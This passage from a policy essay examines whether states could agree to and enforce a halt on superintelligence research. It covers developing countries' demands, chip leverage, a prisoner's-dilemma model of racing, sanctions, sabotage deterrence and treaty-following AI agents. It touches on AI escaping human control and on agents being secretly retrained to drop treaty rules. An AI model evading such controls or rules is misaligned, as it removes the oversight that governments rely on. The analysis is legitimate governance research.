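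None of these trade-based designs settles whether AI states would restrain their own governments. Trager and colleagues deliberately leave out military AI, on which they expect slower progress. O'Keefe admits that a state may regulate its companies more strictly than its own projects, or treat a national champion leniently for security reasons. A country without advanced AI could open all its data centres to inspectors while the AI states' armed forces continued to develop AI without restriction.

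### What states without advanced AI want

In their public statements, developing countries tend to ask for access to AI more than for limits on it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that AI governance must include access for all, especially in developing countries short of computing power, talent, data and money. In its 2023 Havana declaration, the Group of 77, an alliance of more than 130 developing countries including India, rejected technological monopolies that hold back their development.

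After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, described the NPT system as "nuclear apartheid". India stayed out of the treaty, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it reactors and fuel. A government that remembers this might refuse to join an AI treaty and wait for a better offer. Withholding chips from states that don't join would work only if the suppliers were willing to refuse a customer as large as India.

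China appeals to the same countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and called for a greater voice for developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote China's resolution on helping those countries build their AI abilities. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

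China has an interest in this position because American chip controls are aimed at it. It might abandon it if offered a privileged place. In the 1960s China condemned the NPT as a superpower monopoly, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Under MIRI's draft, only China and the United States would have a veto.

### Benefits and dependence

A treaty could give a state access to advanced AI without making it independent of the supplier. When the American export order took Claude Fable 5 off the market, a country whose tax office or hospitals depended on the model would have had to find a replacement overnight.

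AI states have reasons to prefer this kind of access. The American think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that benefit sharing may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. Such help would improve services in the receiving country and give the supplier a customer that would find it hard to switch suppliers.

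But giving recipients more independence could weaken the treaty. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Belfield describes a chip that slows down or stops unless it regularly receives signed permission from another party. Such chips would make cheating much less attractive, but the recipient's AI would run only as long as somebody abroad approved.

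Sharing control of the permissions would help. Several countries could hold parts of the key, so that no single government could switch off another's chips, and the treaty could allow a shutdown only after a finding by inspectors. Countries could also jointly own a supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or develop AI systems with its members' money and distribute them to countries that the market serves poorly. It would still depend on a few companies if it bought the systems. To develop its own, it would need a frontier laboratory, and MIRI's draft would not let it train a new frontier model.

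### The leverage they have

Some countries without leading AI companies control things those companies need. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. ASML's machines come from the Netherlands, and Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other essential parts or designs. Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, but it would be an awkward partner in a treaty led by China, which claims it as a province.

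An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use this position to secure access. They could host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed service, invest in those companies, and demand the same commercial terms as American customers. If the US government refused, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

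The essay's economic case is that a model creates value only in combination with factories, workers, customers and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to the people who provide these things. That is plausible while AI still needs human workers, but the essay also considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. In that future, foreign factory owners and customers would have little bargaining power.

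The advice has limited use for most countries. Kenya, for example, has no equivalent of ASML, and threatening to buy Chinese AI instead of American AI gives it leverage only if the seller values its market or diplomatic support. The strategy also gives governments a financial reason to oppose a treaty to stop frontier AI, because a government that has invested billions in AI companies and promised them electricity will lose money if they stop.

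### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal reflects the fear that middle powers will lose out whichever superpower wins the AI race. They would agree among themselves to prevent superintelligence, then press the United States and China to join. Members would accept checks like those in MIRI's draft. They would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a non-member's AI research exceeded agreed limits, members would respond together, first with stricter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

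The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The European Union and India could just about meet both conditions by themselves, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of the population. The rich middle powers (the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia) together have around 30% of output but only about 9% of the world's people, so they would have to win over India or several other large developing countries. Those countries could demand a lot in return, probably in the form of access to AI.

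As the coalition grew, outsiders would lose more trade and members would lose less. Its supporters hope each superpower would eventually see an advantage in joining before the other, since the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone.

An obvious objection is that Washington would draw members away one at a time. It could offer one government lower tariffs, threaten to withdraw military protection from another, and promise a third the chips that the coalition could not supply. American diplomats are already recruiting partners individually. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined an American-led diplomatic framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Washington would not need to win over every member, because the coalition would lose much of its hold over chips if the Netherlands or Taiwan left.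 It could also use the chip supply chain against the coalition, because the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced chipmaking machines in San Diego.

The coalition's supporters acknowledge the problem and suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. But the Japanese and Polish governments, at least, would fear a trading bloc's penalties less than losing American military protection. The supporters also concede that the coalition would hold only if its members' leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival. A government that joined mainly to get better terms for access to AI would have little reason to stay once the United States offered the same.

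## Would states join such a treaty, and could it be enforced?

Middle powers might pressure the United States and China, but a ban on AI research could work only if both joined, because their companies do most frontier AI development. Neither government wants a ban now. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

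The United States is ahead in AI, so it would lose more from a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

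China might gain more from a ban, since it is behind and short of the best chips. A ban would stop it from catching up, but would also stop the United States from building something China could not match. MIRI's draft would give China one of only two vetoes. But Chinese leaders could easily see the treaty as an attempt by the United States to preserve its lead, and they would have to let American inspectors into their data centres.

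### A game with two players

A simple game shows what would have to change. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between halting work towards superintelligence and racing for it. The payoffs are invented, and only their rough proportions matter. If both halt, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning but also loses 2 through spending and tension.

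| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in this form of it a promise to halt is worthless because each state does better by breaking it.

Now suppose that any race, even one with a single racer, has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

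| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
| A races | −1, −19 | −11.8, −11.8 |

If B halts, A should now halt too. But if B races, A faces the danger whatever it does, and still does better by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the two states can settle on both halting or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should halt only if it is at least 88% sure that B will.

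Inspectors can change the result even for governments that see little danger. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a cheating state in time to stop its project, and that a state loses 5 through sanctions if caught.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Confidence in the other state needed to halt, without inspections | Chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
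| 0% | No level is enough | 67% |
| 5% | No level is enough | 47% |
| 10% | 88% | None |
| 30% | 20% | None |

At 10% and above, a state that races alone expects to lose even if nobody catches it. Inspections would then mainly reassure each side that the other had halted.

A state that is ahead is harder to persuade to halt. If A would win a two-sided race 80% of the time, it prefers that race to a mutual halt unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 4%. If that chance is 10%, A needs to be 93% sure that B will halt before it does so itself, while B needs to be only 64% sure of A. This fits the positions of Washington and Beijing fairly well, though the danger may itself depend on the size of the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models developers who can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A close race tempts all of them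 to cut corners, while a developer far ahead has room to be careful.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the sceptical government will still be tempted to cheat, and the worried one will know it. In this game, inspectors would need a 64% chance of catching the sceptical government if it cheated.

### Would China cheat?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued against relying on a treaty and called the hope for one "fanciful". He reasoned that a government that fears superintelligence will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to break an agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

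In the game, the prize grows along with the danger. If racing alone is worth 50 instead of 10, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed a third before a state would rather halt when the other does. Aschenbrenner's argument is strong for anyone who thinks the winner would control the AI it had built. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve the problem of control in time, so the winner may get no prize. Most of the disagreement about a treaty is about whether they will solve it, a technical question that diplomats cannot settle.

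*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) doubts that states would keep to a moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would continue its own work for fear that the other was continuing in secret. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a bad precedent, since Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

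But Hendrycks and colleagues also think a race for dominance endangers every state. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. So they agree with much of MIRI's diagnosis but reject a voluntary moratorium.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft treaty would support each country's own efforts to check. The Soviet programme is weak evidence against such an agreement, because the treaty it broke had no inspectors. It is better evidence against a ban on research, because if thousands of people could work on banned weapons for years without outsiders learning the scale of it, a small team with a few chips could probably hide too. The detection rates required in the game seem out of reach for small experiments.

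### Sanctions and chips

Heavier penalties can make up for some missed violations. In the game's first version, which has no risk of catastrophe, raising the penalty from 5 to 20 lowers the required detection rate from 67% to 33%.

Under MIRI's draft, members would start with ordinary pressure, such as diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. They would also refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This would hurt a country that wanted to keep up with the frontier, but it would work slowly if that country already had a large stock of chips. Chinese companies may already hold around a million restricted Nvidia chips, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate.

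The draft leaves existing chips in place, so a government could expel the inspectors and soon start a large training run, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead relies on other members noticing a violation quickly and being willing to act.

Sanctions would be least credible against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Each could veto a council decision against itself, and few governments could afford to cut off trade with either. The main thing holding them to the agreement would be the knowledge that if one resumed the race, the other would too. That would deter an open breach but not a secret one.

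### Protective actions

If pressure failed, members of MIRI's draft agreement could take what it calls "protective actions". A member could act on credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, whether or not the country involved had joined. The options include cyberattacks to sabotage the work, seizure of chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy hardware and facilities.

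Under the draft, force must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and stop once the threat is over. It may not use the occasion to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions or treat it as aggression.

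The legal basis for such strikes is shaky. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers accept earlier action only when an attack is imminent, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could consent to strikes on one another, but a country that never joined would not have given that consent.

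The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe when it matters most, because a government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to check whether the attacker met the conditions. Between the United States and China, a strike could lead to nuclear war, so each might doubt that the other would carry one out. The threat of a strike is more believable against a small country, which is one reason states without advanced AI may dislike the agreement's enforcement provisions.

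### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of force can restrain an AI race even without a treaty. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In their account, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it, and AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state that understands this will not try, because it expects to lose the project.

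A rival's threats can escalate from spying on a project to secretly degrading its training runs, openly attacking its computers, and finally bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell one another in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres away from cities, and make them more transparent to outsiders.

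Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Satellites can show a new data centre, but not whether the researchers inside have found a much better training method.

It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a laboratory may automate its research gradually over several years, and it might be that no single step looks like grounds for war. Rivals may act too late if they wait until they are certain, so those who fear this will want to strike early.

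In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction discourages states from attacking first, but MAIM depends on states being willing to do so. Sabotage may also delay a company by only weeks, because the company can keep copies of its model's weights in several places and restart an interrupted training run. A missile would do more damage, but at a far greater risk to the country that fired it.

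Despite these objections, the threat could still deter some projects, because a government may hesitate to put a hundred billion dollars into one that has even a one-in-three chance of being wrecked. But it would restrain only the largest and most visible projects, and nobody would know exactly where the limit was. Bessent's remarks suggest that the threat has not stopped Washington from trying to stay ahead. MAIM is more convincing as a forecast of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that keeping MAIM stable would require care.

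### What force can reach

A large data centre is a good target. Its location is known, and replacing it takes years and billions of dollars. An attacker can disable it by hitting its transformers or cooling plant, perhaps without killing many people. If it is far from a city, the attacker also has less reason to hold back.

A research group has none of these weaknesses. A government that wanted to destroy its few chips would have to find the right office, perhaps in the middle of a city, and the group could buy replacements within weeks. The group's main assets are its members' knowledge and a few files that they can copy. Bombing cannot destroy a training method, so a government determined to stop the group by force would end up targeting its members. Assassins have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and few governments would sign a treaty that exposed computer scientists to the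 same risk.

Force can also drive research into secrecy. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq went on to build a larger and more secret bomb programme. That programme still needed industrial plants, which inspectors found and dismantled after the 1991 war. A secret algorithm research programme would leave inspectors much less to find.

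If states use force at all, they can use it mainly to enforce the limits on chips and training. Protective actions might stop someone from using a forbidden method on 100,000 chips, but to restrict the research itself, a treaty would have to rely on national police and courts, and on researchers' willingness to obey.

### Treaty-following AI

A newer proposal would build part of the enforcement into the AI systems. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi of the Institute for Law & AI suggest that states could deploy AI agents that obey their users except when an instruction would break a particular treaty. Two governments would agree on the text, have their developers design agents to follow it, and give each other a way to confirm that they had done so.

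A basic weakness of treaties is that a government can sign in good faith and change its mind later. If its laboratories and ministries depended on AI agents that refused to help with a breach, the government would have to do the work with people or build different agents. Both take time and involve more potential informants. Such refusals would be most useful once AI systems do nearly all the research and a secret project needs very few people.

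A treaty that relied on approved AI agents would still need inspectors. Each side would have to know that the other was using the approved agents everywhere, including in secret laboratories, and had not secretly retrained a copy. Current alignment methods cannot guarantee that a model will follow a rule under pressure. The agents would also have to interpret phrases such as "materially advance toward ASI", on which human experts would disagree. An American agent and a Chinese one might each interpret the same article in its own government's favour.

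For now, treaty-following agents look more useful for narrow rules that are easy to state. An agent could follow a rule against launching training runs above 10²⁴ operations with little interpretation, but deciding whether a new optimiser is a significant advance would be much harder.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments often discussed controlling AI in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The appeal did not propose stopping research.

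The most ambitious timetable comes from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who urged countries at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

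The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers are accountable for safety (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Regulators in those industries check products and operators but do not restrict most of the underlying science. Guterres's proposal likewise would not limit AI research. The only new binding ban he asked for was on lethal autonomous weapons.

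The Barbados summit also showed why a research ban would struggle to win support at the UN. Its host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted frontier models to stay under human control, but also proposed shared regional pools of chips and more investment in AI in developing countries.

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety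 group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. The call doesn't restrict research, and it commits signatories to protecting society "while enabling research, innovation and the wider use of AI" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office's announcement lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but not limits on research. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and an agreement to address that risk might eventually have to cover some research. Because the United States and China belong to the G20, the compact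 could include the two governments missing from the Paris Call, but their membership may just as easily weaken it.

The talks between the United States and China matter most. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The governments did not settle on a name for the dialogue, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House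 said the next exchange would take place by November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Their dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so it does not limit research.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but not how they develop it. In the same week, the US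 Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips.

An incident channel is still a plausible first step towards something stronger. Scher and colleagues want to reach their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, because arms control has usually developed that way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban that August. But both leaders knew they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October. Trump and Xi have had no comparable scare over AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are on the agenda.
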